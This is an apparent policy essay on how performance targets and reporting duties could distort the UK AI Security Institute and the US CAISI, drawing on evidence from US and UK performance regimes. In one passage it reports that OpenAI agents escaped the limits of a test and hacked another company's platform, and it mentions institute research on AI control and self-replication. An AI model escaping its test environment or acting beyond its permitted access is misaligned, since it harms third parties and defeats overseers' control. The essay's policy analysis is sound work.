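# How performance reporting mandates could distort government AI safety institutes

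## The institutes and the reporting rules they face

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Like other public bodies, both must account for the taxpayers' money they spend. Governments often require such bodies to set goals, measure their progress in numbers and publish the results every year. British and American governments have applied such rules to schools, hospitals and research agencies since the 1990s, with mixed results. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have worked under a strong version of these rules so far.

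### The AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government formed in 2023 to study the most capable AI models. It opened as the AI Safety Institute later that year, around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced its present name, the AI Security Institute, in a speech in Munich. According to Startups Magazine's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*, Kyle wanted the institute to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks, fraud and weapons development, and to work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

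The AI Security Institute (AISI) is well funded by the standards of its field. In mid-2026 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of publicly funded computing and more than £15 million to give out in research grants. Out-Law News, a law firm's news service, reported that the government had pledged it £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, which would cover a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year. The AI package that the chancellor announced in October 2026 added more (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) put AISI's part of that package at £120 million.

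The institute is best known for testing AI models, much of it before developers release them (pre-deployment testing). Staff examine, for example, how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, or whether its safeguards prevent misuse. Other teams do research that isn't tied to a model's release. They study whether AI systems behave as their makers intend (alignment), how people could oversee a system that does not (control), and whether models could conduct AI research or copy themselves without help. The institute also maintains Inspect, a free software tool for testing models.

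Developers get the results first and sometimes publish them. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer, reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. The public gets the Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of tests in fields including cyber, chemistry and biology, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Parliament gets some of the findings from ministers. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told MPs that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

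The institute also gives advice. On 30 November 2026 its two directors published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The same day, Burnham described the risks to a parliamentary committee and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. In a tally of publications, the letter would count as one item, the same as a blog post about a software update.

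AISI has no regulatory powers, and it sees unreleased models because companies agree to show them. After OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked another company's platform, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan in September 2026. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether ministers were considering statutory requirements. Burnham's announcements in November kept to voluntary measures. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

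The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Burnham's government broke the department up. According to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (22 July), science and innovation went to the business department and online safety went to the culture department. AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The fact sheet also announced an AI Taskforce inside a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lord Vallance chairs the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). At the end of November, the footer of the institute's website still placed AISI in DSIT.

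The leadership changed too. An interim director ran AISI in mid-2026, and by November de Zoete and Burnikell had taken over. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, gave up both full-time posts at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Within about five months, AISI had a new parent department, new directors and a new claim on public money. Any target ministers had set for it in the spring would have come due under different people.

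### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards and has almost no regulatory role. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, dropping the word "safety".

CAISI does similar work to AISI, which had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. CAISI still has a strong technical reputation. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

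CAISI's duties include managing voluntary testing agreements with AI companies, evaluating foreign models and, at least in theory, coordinating other federal agencies on AI risks. No statute defines these duties, and neither companies nor the rest of the government have to act on CAISI's findings, so it is easy to overrule. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Transformer reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with CAISI's role, that the testing continued. A yearly count of published assessments would therefore have fallen sharply in 2026 even though the staff carried on much as before.

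### What a performance reporting mandate is

A performance reporting mandate is a legal or administrative duty to set goals, measure progress and report it on a fixed cycle, usually a year. Mandates vary widely in strength, depending on the goal, the reporting cycle and the consequence. The goal can be as loose as "make technology safe" or as tight as a number. The consequence, or sanction, is whatever happens to the body or its managers because of the reported result. It might be lost funding, dismissal or bad press, but often there is no consequence.

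An invented example of pre-deployment testing can illustrate the other terms. Suppose an institute publishes the number of models it tests each year before their release. That number is an indicator, a quantity that someone tracks and reports, with no required level. If a minister then requires the institute to test 20 models by the end of March, the indicator becomes a target, because it now has a required level and a deadline. The target also carries a sanction if the finance ministry will cut the institute's next budget for missing it.

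The tests are outputs, the things that the institute produces. The outcome is the change that the tests should bring about. For instance, a developer might repair a safeguard that the testers had broken, so that a criminal who later tries to attack a hospital's network with the model fails. Nobody can count the attacks that did not happen, so officials who want a number will tend to count tests instead. The number of tests then becomes a proxy measure, a countable substitute for a goal that nobody can measure directly.

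CAISI's recent history shows how far apart an output and an outcome can be. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days before it went offline, and the centre's lead, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Yet the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and cabinet members, and Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have had little influence on it. A performance report would still have counted the test in full.

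Targets can also change what people do. Staff who are short of their 20 models might pick small, easy ones, or enter two versions of the same model as separate tests. This is called gaming, which means improving the reported figure in ways that do not serve the goal behind it, or that harm it. A manager might also take a researcher off a three-year project on controlling AI systems to get the last few tests done. This is not cheating, but it moves effort from unmeasured work to measured work, which is called crowding out. It reduces the effort spent on long-term research, whose value nobody can judge within one reporting cycle.

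Two complications are particular to these institutes. First, companies choose whether to hand over their models, so the number of models tested depends on their cooperation as well as the institute's effort. A manager could miss the target because one developer withdrew. Second, AISI and CAISI produce many numbers about AI, which readers can easily mistake for numbers about the institutes. For example, the five-month doubling that Narayan reported to Parliament is a measurement of AI models and doesn't show how well AISI is run.

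### What AISI reports now

AISI is part of a department and does not file its own accounts, so its formal performance reporting has gone through DSIT. DSIT (2026) published its annual report and accounts for the year to March 2026 on 14 July, eight days before the fact sheet that announced the department's break-up.

Emran Mian, the department's most senior official, spent a few sentences of the opening statement on AISI. He said it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, published its first trends report, secured access agreements with the major developers and grown to over 100 technical staff. He also described Inspect as "an international reference point for AI evaluations".

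These figures describe outputs and resources. None comes with a target, so a reader can't tell whether 30 models is a lot. It is also unclear whether the 30 cover that year or the institute's whole existence. The passage is a fair short account of what AISI does, but it is little help in judging how well AISI does it.

In its structured reporting, DSIT grouped its performance under four priority outcomes, which a new ministerial team had introduced partway through the year, and tracked 12 key indicators across them. AISI came under the third outcome, "technology you can trust", which covers safe technology with a particular focus on keeping children healthy online. Oddly, that outcome's only key indicator was the percentage of UK adults who say they have encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online in a four-week period.

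That figure was the only number attached to AISI's outcome for the year in question, and AISI's work has almost no bearing on it. The percentage would move after a bad month on social media, but not if the institute discovered that a new model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon and persuaded the developer to fix it. DSIT had an innocent reason for the choice. It drew its indicators from official statistics and other public sources, as measures of the broad areas it hoped to influence, and there is no national statistic for the safety of frontier AI. The department also wrote that it was updating the indicators.

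The department's list of principal risks has the same gap. DSIT had ten at the end of the year, including the collapse of a research university and outages in public-facing services, but AI is not named in any of them.

By the three-part test, AISI's mandate was very weak. The goal was broad, the cycle was annual, and DSIT attached no published consequence to the result. However, DSIT also agreed an internal delivery plan for 2025–26 but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot rule out a private target for the institute.

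The break-up of DSIT has probably separated AISI from the harmful-content indicator, since online safety went to the culture department and AISI to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office's next set of outcomes could include the first indicators designed for AISI. The Cabinet Office probably has a stronger incentive to write them than DSIT had, because the prime minister now chairs a committee on AI and there is the October money to account for, though this is an inference from the new arrangements. No such indicators have come to light.

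### How the Results Act reaches CAISI

Performance reporting in the US federal government is based on the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which Congress overhauled in 2010. The Act requires each large federal agency to publish a strategic plan every four years. Each year, the agency must also publish a performance plan with measurable goals and later report whether it met them. Scholars of public administration have long disagreed about how well the Act has worked.

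The Act binds the Department of Commerce. NIST, a bureau of the department, supplies goals and figures for its own part of the department's plan, and CAISI is an office within NIST. The Act therefore applies to CAISI only indirectly, and only if officials at Commerce or NIST decide to write a goal about it, which they are not required to do. A department may combine smaller activities in its plan, and an office with a $10 million appropriation is small by federal standards. It is unconfirmed whether any current Commerce or NIST indicator names CAISI.

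If officials did write such a goal, missing it would carry greater consequences under the Act than CAISI faces now. Under the 2010 overhaul, an agency that misses a goal for one year must draw up an improvement plan. After two years in a row, it must explain to Congress what it will do. After three, the White House budget office must send Congress recommendations, which can include shrinking or ending the programme. CAISI has already lost a director in four days, so that last step might not seem remote.

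The Act also makes an exception that suits research bodies. If an agency cannot feasibly put a goal in measurable form, the budget office may let it describe success in words, so a goal for CAISI need not be numerical.

### The reporting clauses in the 2026 bills

Three proposals in Congress would write the centre into law, and each includes reporting duties. The proposals have similar titles but differ in substance.

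The earliest is the US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced on 26 February. Section 105, headed "Progress report", calls for a single report, within a year of enactment, on a separate programme of testbeds (facilities for trying out AI systems) that NIST would run with the Department of Energy. The report's contents would be mostly contractual: agreements, schedules, deliverables and sums of money. The section does not require the centre to report on its own performance. The centre's only yearly report under the bill would summarise what members of an outside consortium had contributed to its work.

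Of the requirements in the three texts, the testbed programme's evaluation comes closest to measuring results. Officials would have to develop metrics, use them within three years to judge the programme's success, and send Congress the findings. But the Senate bill's metrics cover how well the programme encourages collaboration and how much it increases the use of AI in government and business. A testbed that discovered a serious danger, and so discouraged people from using a system, would do badly on the second measure.

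The other two proposals come from the US House of Representatives, and their reporting clauses share much of their wording. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft dated 2 June. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated 16 June, is narrower and came before the House Science Committee. It would give the centre another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, though its last lines still use the old one.

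Under either text, two congressional committees would receive a report every year, within 90 days of the president's budget request. The report would have to contain the centre's budget, an account of its consultations with other agencies, an assessment of its staffing gaps, and a review of new AI capabilities that bear on national security. It would also have to describe "any goals, priorities, and metrics" for guiding and evaluating the centre's activities.

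Because the clause covers "any" metrics, on a plain reading the official who submits the report would have to describe whatever metrics the centre has, and could comply by reporting that it has few or none. That official is the commerce secretary under the AI Security and Innovation Act and the centre's director under the Great American AI Act. The clause does not set a level for any metric or require a comparison of one year's results with the last. However, the report gives a committee a yearly occasion to ask why the metrics are so limited, and the duty could become more demanding as a result.

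The comparison with foreign AI is a firmer requirement. Every report under the AI Security and Innovation Act would have to compare the capabilities of American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries, which in US law means China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Great American AI Act would add adoption rates and investment in infrastructure to the comparison. The gap between American and Chinese models seems the most likely part of these reports to make headlines. The comparison is useful intelligence for Congress, but CAISI has very little control over the gap, so it would be a poor measure of the centre's own performance. A committee could easily start to treat it as one.

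| | Senate bill, S. 3952 | Great American AI Act draft | AI Security and Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the centre | Inside NIST | Commerce Department | Inside NIST |
| Yearly report | On the consortium's contributions | On the centre | On the centre |
| Metrics | For the testbed programme, with an evaluation within three years | A description of any that the centre has | A description of any that the centre has |
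| Foreign comparison in the yearly report | None | Capabilities, adoption, infrastructure | Capabilities |
| Authorised funding | No sum in the section on the centre | $100 million a year for 2027–29, plus fees | $20 million a year for 2027–32 |
| Expiry | Seven years, for the testbed programme only | Three years | Five years |

Neither House text sets a penalty for a poor report, but both have a sunset clause that may create similar pressure. The centre's legal basis would expire three years after enactment under the draft and five years after under the narrower bill. Members deciding whether to renew it would have only a few annual reports to consult, so together those reports could strongly affect whether the centre continues. This is a guess about how Congress would behave, but managers at the centre would have good reason to expect the same.

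The funding and powers in each bill would also affect what CAISI had to count. The Great American AI Act's $100 million a year would raise the centre's budget slightly above AISI's as of mid-2026. The act would also give it a job closer to a regulator's, licensing the private auditors who would examine AI developers and suspending or revoking their licences. Licences granted and audits received are easy to count. The AI Security and Innovation Act would leave the centre roughly as it is, with voluntary agreements and an explicit bar on regulatory or enforcement authority. Transformer reported that lawmakers sought more than the bill's $20 million a year, but that this was the most House rules allowed. Both bills only authorise the money, and Congress would still have to appropriate it each year.

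The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. The House Science Committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act in the last week of June. The Great American AI Act was still a draft when Transformer described it that summer. By then a provision overriding state AI laws had put off most Democrats, and the sponsors were trying to pass parts of the act separately. It is unconfirmed whether any of the three has moved since. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bills it has not passed will lapse.

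Even if one of the bills becomes law, CAISI will have a duty to report but no numerical target. A strong mandate might be a Cabinet Office target for the number of models AISI tests in a year, with its next budget depending on the result, or a congressional demand that CAISI complete a fixed number of assessments before lawmakers renew the centre. It is also unconfirmed whether anyone has published a study of performance mandates at either institute. A before-and-after study would need an institute that had worked under such a target, and neither seems to have done so. Predictions about AISI and CAISI therefore have to be inferred from other public bodies, some of which have worked under targets and sanctions for decades.

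## What US and UK performance regimes achieved

Since the 1990s the American and British governments have tried at least six performance regimes, which differed most in the consequences of missing a goal. An American agency that missed a goal in 1999 had to explain why in its annual report, whereas the chief executive of an English hospital that missed one in 2002 could lose their job.

| Regime | Who set the goals | Who checked | What followed from failure |
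|---|---|---|---|
| Government Performance and Results Act, US, 1993 | Each agency | Congress and its auditors | An explanation in the annual report |
| Program Assessment Rating Tool, US, 2000s | Agencies, with the White House budget office | The budget office | A poor rating and often a smaller budget request |
| GPRA Modernization Act, US, 2010 | Agencies, with the budget office for shared goals | Agency leaders, in regular reviews | An improvement plan, then explanations and proposals to Congress |
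| Public Service Agreements, UK, 1998–2010 | The Treasury and each department | The Treasury and, from 2001, a unit serving the prime minister | Pressure from the centre, but no automatic cut |
| NHS star ratings, England, 2001–05 | The health department | The health department, later an inspectorate | Public shaming and possible dismissal of the chief executive |
| Outcome Delivery Plans, UK, from 2021 | Each department, with the Treasury and Cabinet Office | The Treasury and Cabinet Office | No published penalty |

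### What the Results Act changed

The 1993 Results Act left agencies to write their own goals. Congress expected performance to improve mainly through better information. Managers would see which programmes were failing, and lawmakers would move money towards the ones that succeeded.

The information in US agencies' annual reports improved. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, spent ten years grading the reports of 24 large agencies, giving each between 12 and 60 points for how well it disclosed results. *Ten Years of Results from the Results Act* (Ellig 2010) put the average at 31 points for 1999 and 36 for 2008. Mercatus had raised its standards over the decade, so the scores understate the improvement. After regrading four of the best early reports, Ellig estimated the true improvement at about 75%, though four reports are a small basis for that estimate.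 The Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent, went from 22 points to 35.

More US federal managers also reported having measures of their programmes' outcomes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, first surveyed them in 1997, when 32% said they had such measures to a great extent. By 2007 the share was 49%.

Managers did not use performance information much more than before. According to Ellig, the share who relied on it to allocate resources went from 45% in 1997 to 50% in 2007, a change too small to be statistically significant. The only use that clearly grew was in deciding how to reward staff, which rose from 38% to 51%.

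Managers' use of performance information did not increase over the next decade either. GAO's *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021) combined 11 survey questions into an index of use that runs from 1 ("no extent") to 5 ("very great extent"). The index stood at 3.46 in 2007 and 3.39 in 2017, then rose to 3.64 in 2020. The 2020 survey went to about 4,000 managers and had a response rate of 56%. GAO did not investigate why the score rose, but the survey ran in the second half of 2020, so the pandemic may have contributed. Even then, 60% of managers who had performance information said they used it when changing how they worked, compared with 65% in 1997. Commerce scored 3.44, third-lowest of the 24 agencies.

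It is harder to tell whether the Act's routines made anyone use the data. Ellig found that managers in agencies with better reports were more likely to say they used performance information. Compared with no report, an average report was associated with a 10 to 22 percentage point increase in the share of managers who said this, depending on the type of use. But Ellig had only 46 observations, and the surveys could not show whether programmes improved as a result.

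In *Does Involvement in Performance Management Routines Encourage Performance Information Use?* (2012), the public administration scholars Donald Moynihan and Stéphane Lavertu found that managers who took part in these routines tended to use the data to refine goals and measures, as the routines required. They were mostly no more likely than others to use it to run their programmes. Committed leaders and regular discussion of the results made more difference.

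The 2010 overhaul of the Act put more weight on such discussion by requiring agency leaders to review data on their priority goals at regular meetings. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2017) reported that overall use of performance data had fallen since 2007, but that the meetings had improved the programmes they covered. This judgement came from managers' own answers, and well-run programmes may simply hold more of these meetings.

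In 2024 Congress also made a broader annual review compulsory, and agencies have been slow to comply. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026) examined four agencies and found that only Homeland Security had held its 2025 review. The State Department said it had been restructuring, and the Treasury had worked on its next strategic plan instead. Officials at the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, said the White House budget office had told them not to hold a review, but they had no document confirming this. The budget office did not answer GAO's questions, and GAO could recommend improvements but not require them.

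This matters for CAISI because the 2010 law's heaviest penalty, a recommendation to shrink or end a programme, also depends on the budget office. The office has let agencies skip their reviews, so it may be slow to make that recommendation.

### The Rating Tool and the budget

George W. Bush's administration tried to connect results to money more directly. Its Program Assessment Rating Tool, first released in 2003, used a questionnaire to score each federal programme out of 100. Results counted for half of the score, purpose and design for a fifth, management for a fifth, and planning for a tenth. A programme needed 85 points for the top rating, Effective, and was rated Ineffective if it scored below 50. Whatever the score, the budget office could also label a programme Results Not Demonstrated if it lacked proper goals or the data to judge them.

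The political scientists John Gilmour and David Lewis tested whether the scores affected the president's budget requests, and Ellig summarises their results. In the fiscal 2004 budget, high scores helped programmes in departments that the researchers classed as Democratic. In Republican departments, high scores made no difference or were associated with lower requests. In the next year's budget, politics had little effect, and each extra point was associated with 0.40% to 0.47% more recommended funding. The effect was concentrated in small programmes, where each point was associated with 1.28% more.

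Ellig cites a GAO estimate that programme scores explained only about 15% of the variation in the president's budget requests. In the 2006 budget, the president proposed cuts to 86% of programmes rated Ineffective, but also to 35% of those rated Effective.

Congress, which sets the budgets, took much less interest. It rejected most of the new budget formats that tied spending to results. One budget office examiner recalled that a congressional committee thought the performance information had produced "a lot of paper but nothing they found useful".

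### Britain's agreements, plans and star ratings

Public Service Agreements began in 1998, when the Treasury attached performance targets to each department's multi-year budget. There were several hundred targets at first, but later spending reviews cut the number. From 2001 a Delivery Unit tracked the targets that mattered most to Prime Minister Tony Blair. A department that missed a target could expect difficult meetings but did not automatically lose money. The coalition government scrapped the agreements in 2010.

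Few researchers have measured how such targets affected performance, according to *Performance Management and Public Service Improvement* (Andrews, 2014), a review for a Welsh government commission. In one study it covers, George Boyne and Alex Chen examined local versions of the agreements, which English councils signed with central government, and linked the targets to better school exam results. Another study, of Welsh councils, suggested that performance may get worse as the number of targets grows.

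Outcome Delivery Plans, which began in 2021, are a milder version of the agreements. Departments agree on their priority outcomes and indicators with the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, and there is no published penalty for a bad year. DSIT's reporting on AISI was of this milder kind.

NHS star ratings were much harsher. Every year from 2001 to 2005, each English hospital and ambulance service received between zero and three stars, largely according to whether it had met national targets. Three-star hospitals earned more freedom from central control. Officials could name and shame a failing hospital and sack its chief executive, according to LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*. Gwyn Bevan, who had helped to develop the ratings, and Christopher Hood called this "targets and terror". Before the ratings, failing hospitals had tended to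 get extra money.

### Waiting times in England and Scotland

Scotland had a similar health service and was also spending more on it, but it did not adopt the English regime, which made it an unusually good comparison. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares how long patients in the two countries waited for planned hospital treatment.

England's target was that by March 2001 nobody should wait more than 18 months. The limit then fell in steps to six months in December 2005. Officials checked progress every month and published each hospital's results. Scotland later lowered its limit from 12 months to nine, but it did not publish results by hospital or make managers' jobs depend on them.

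The researchers compared the two years before April 1999 with the four years from April 2000. They subtracted the change in Scottish waiting times from the change in English ones, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique. The data covered 10% of planned admissions in England and 50% in Scotland.

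By this calculation, the English policy cut the average wait by 13 days. At the 90th percentile, where only one in ten patients waited longer, it cut the wait by 55 days. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer.

Most of that gap came from longer waits in Scotland. After adjusting for the general trend, the paper estimates that the average English wait barely changed after 2000, while the average Scottish wait rose by 12 days. Near the back of the queue, English waits fell by about a week and Scottish waits rose by 48 days. The finding therefore depends on whether English waits would also have lengthened without targets.

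Without the regime, English waits would probably have followed a similar path to Scotland's. Waits in Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no such regime either, did so. English and Scottish trends had also been close before the policy, except for some early improvement among the longest English waits. When the researchers allowed for differences in spending, staffing and health needs, the estimated effect on the average wait grew slightly, to 16 days. The team had already reached a similar result with other waiting-list data in Propper, Sutton and colleagues' *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008). The size of the effect depended on whether they used published or unpublished figures, but both showed long waits in England becoming less common relative to Scotland.

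Propper and colleagues checked whether the target had harmed patients it did not cover, as it easily could have, and found little harm. Planned admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, so hospitals had not shortened the queue by treating fewer people. Emergency admissions and the length of hospital stays did not change. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from a base of about 1.7%.

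The targets may not have caused that last result. When the researchers compared English hospitals with one another, death rates were no different in those under the most pressure to meet the target. The mortality figures also cover only patients the hospitals treated, so they don't show what happened to people who dropped off the waiting list.

Scotland later provided something close to a second test when it strengthened accountability for its own targets and caught up with England. LSE describes this as the most striking finding of a later comparison of the four UK health services. The four-hour target for English emergency departments also seems to have helped patients. *When big brother knows best* (Club Troppo, 2018) quotes an abstract that reports a 14% fall in mortality.

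### The average effect across many studies

Hospital waiting times are one of the best cases for targets, but the average result is more modest. *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* (Gerrish, 2016) pooled 2,188 estimates from 49 studies and found that performance management had a small positive effect on average. The effect was substantially larger where high-quality studies recorded signs of good management practice. How an organisation uses its measures therefore seems to matter a great deal, which fits what federal managers said about review meetings.

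A later meta-analysis, *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?* (2023), examined the narrower question of whether public employees do better when their pay depends on their performance. It combined 48 estimates from 13 studies. The overall correlation between such pay and better outcomes was below 0.20, so pay schemes accounted for less than 4% of the variation in outcomes. In studies that used experiments or more than one source of data, the effect was trivial and statistically insignificant. Some of the apparent benefit probably came from asking the same people about both their pay and their performance.

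Andrews was more positive about regimes that cover a whole public service. Studies of schools and local government found that England's tougher regimes produced better results on average than the looser Welsh ones. The tougher regimes did not save money. Many of the studies in the review compared organisations at a single point in time, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

### Whether stronger sanctions explain the results

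This record may be mixed because people respond to a target in proportion to what they stand to lose. If so, strong sanctions would produce more real improvement but also more distortion, while weak ones would mostly produce paperwork.

The best support for this comes from within the English health service. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of patients on its waiting list who would exceed the limit within three months if they weren't treated. When that share rose by one percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients per quarter. It also removed 14 more people from the list and suspended 8 more, so that their waiting time stopped counting. Hospitals therefore removed or suspended roughly one extra patient for every two extra patients they treated.

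Some of those removals and suspensions, which rose as performance improved, were probably legitimate rather than gaming. Waiting lists often include people who have died, moved or had treatment elsewhere, and a manager under pressure has a reason to remove them. The researchers thought the practice was either better management or too small to affect patients' health overall, although they could not follow the people who had left the list.

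Every English hospital faced the same sanctions, so the researchers measured how close each one was to failure, not how severe the punishment would be. The difference between England and Scotland is closer to a test of severity, but England also introduced tighter limits and published each hospital's results, so this comparison alone can't show which part of the English regime caused the difference.

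The American regimes also fit the explanation fairly well. The Results Act had almost no sanctions and barely changed how managers used data. The Rating Tool had a mild sanction and some effect on the president's budget requests.

Other evidence, however, suggests that even strong performance incentives can achieve little. In 1998 Congress tied federal payments for state child support agencies to their performance, a stronger incentive than most federal managers ever face. Gerrish (2017), in *The Effect of the Child Support Performance and Incentive Act of 1998*, could reconstruct three of the five measures that earned payments. Only one of them, cost-effectiveness, improved by a statistically significant amount. The collection of money to send on to other states, which earned no payment, got worse. Performance-related pay has also produced weak results.

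Distortion does not always require sanctions, either. Mercatus was a private research centre that could not cut anyone's budget, but the threat of a low public grade seems to have been enough to distort agencies' behaviour. Ellig accepted that some agencies had surely gamed its grades by looking for the easiest ways to gain points. By the end of the project, about half of the 24 agencies were asking Mercatus for detailed advice each year.

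Publicity can also bring real improvement. Wales stopped publishing school league tables after devolution, and researchers at Bristol concluded that its pupils' exam results at 16 suffered compared with England's. LSE cites this as a sign that naming and shaming works for schools. The tables had an effect without the threat of a new penalty for head teachers.

Weak regimes also have some benefits. The Results Act gave far more managers some measure of what their programmes achieved, and the regular reviews seem to have helped people use these measures. Andrews found no studies showing that the cost of running performance systems had made organisations less efficient, though few researchers had looked.

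The strength of the sanction therefore explains part of the record. It affects how hard people try to improve a number, but whether the public benefits depends on the number and on what people can do to change it. English patients and politicians agreed that long waits were bad, and waiting times are close to what patients care about. Hospitals knew years in advance that the limit would fall and had more money to meet it. Propper and colleagues suggested public agreement, advance notice and extra money as reasons for the policy's success.

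Bevan drew a similar distinction. According to LSE, sanctions can work when a target accurately measures something important and is hard to manipulate, but when the target is only a proxy, gaming can cancel out the benefit. In policing, for example, pressure to meet targets can make the service worse.

### What could turn a report into a target at the institutes

Neither AISI nor CAISI faces anything like the star ratings, so the effects of performance reporting on them have to be inferred from the record of other bodies. That record suggests that an indicator can become a target even if no minister or lawmaker formally sets one, as long as someone who controls money or jobs starts to care about it.

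The sunset clause in the House proposals is the most obvious way CAISI's annual reports could have consequences, since they could influence whether the centre is renewed. But experience with the Results Act suggests that Congress might not look at the numbers very closely. Appropriators had years of performance data on much larger programmes and mostly ignored it. The numbers might get more attention than usual under a sunset clause because, unlike an ordinary annual report, it forces a decision. Lawmakers' views on AI companies, China and state regulation would still affect that decision.

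The White House is probably the greater source of pressure. The Rating Tool had its largest effect on small programmes that needed a new appropriation every year, and CAISI is one of those. If a future administration revived the tool, CAISI could struggle to avoid the Results Not Demonstrated label, because it cannot count the harms that its tests prevent. In the 2008 budget, 22 of the 37 rated programmes that the president proposed to end had that label. The risk of receiving it would give CAISI's staff a strong incentive to find something to count, whether or not it measured safety well.

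Formal ratings may not be necessary to distort an institute's priorities. As far as is known, the White House cited no missed target when it removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI. A director who can be removed that way has good reason to pay attention to any figure that senior officials mention approvingly. If the commerce secretary began to quote the number of Chinese models the centre had evaluated, most directors would be reluctant to let that number fall.

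AISI has more money and a friendlier government, but its Spending Review money will also run out, and the Treasury will want to know what it achieved. The Treasury could then attach a target to the next settlement, as it did with Public Service Agreements, or ask for evidence of results and leave AISI to guess which figures would persuade it. The second approach would look like ordinary budgeting from outside, but AISI might respond to it much as it would to a target.

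The prime minister's interest in AI could have a similar effect on the number of models tested, which DSIT's last annual report put at more than 30 without setting a target. If next year's figure were 22, a member of Parliament or a Treasury official could reasonably ask what had gone wrong, and the directors would know that in advance. Fewer releases or longer tests might be a good explanation, but it is easier to keep the count above 30 than to explain a drop.

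A deliberate target for an AI safety institute, backed by tough sanctions, would lack some of the conditions that helped in English hospitals. Andrews concluded that performance regimes work best when there are enough similar organisations to compare. Propper and colleagues studied more than 180 English hospitals with sizeable waiting lists. The manager of a hospital that missed the limit while its neighbours met it had to explain why. Britain has one AISI, and its nearest American counterpart is far smaller. A minister would have no good way to tell whether a missed target reflected poor management, an uncooperative developer or a target that was wrong from the start.

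Giving AI safety institutes advance notice of targets would also be difficult. The health department could announce in 2000 that waits must fall to six months by 2005, because a six-month wait would mean the same thing in both years. AI models change so quickly that a five-year schedule of required tests could be out of date before the first annual report.

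## Whether counts of tests and findings can stand for safety

The English waiting-time targets had the advantage that a shorter wait is good in itself. Nobody has a comparable number for the safety of advanced AI, so an official setting a target for AISI or CAISI would have to choose a proxy that can be counted. How much harm that did would depend on how closely the count tracked safety and who could change it.

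### Taking the part for the whole

Governments that manage a service by targets assume that the part they measure can represent the whole. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this assumption synecdoche, after the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole.

Bevan and Hood separate a government's priority work from the rest, then sort the priority work by how well it can be measured. A little of it has good measures, which an official can read like a dial to know how things stand. More of it has imperfect measures, which an earlier study of performance indicators had compared to tin openers because a bad reading is a reason to look inside. That reading might be a false alarm, and a good one might hide a real problem. The remaining priority work has no usable data.

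On this account, a target regime is sound only if it is safe to ignore lower-priority work and work without data. The dials (measures that show performance directly) must also be good enough to judge the priority work that has data, either alone or together with the tin openers (measures that only prompt further inquiry). Bevan and Hood thought these conditions hard to meet even where everyone reports honestly, and harder once managers manipulate the figures.

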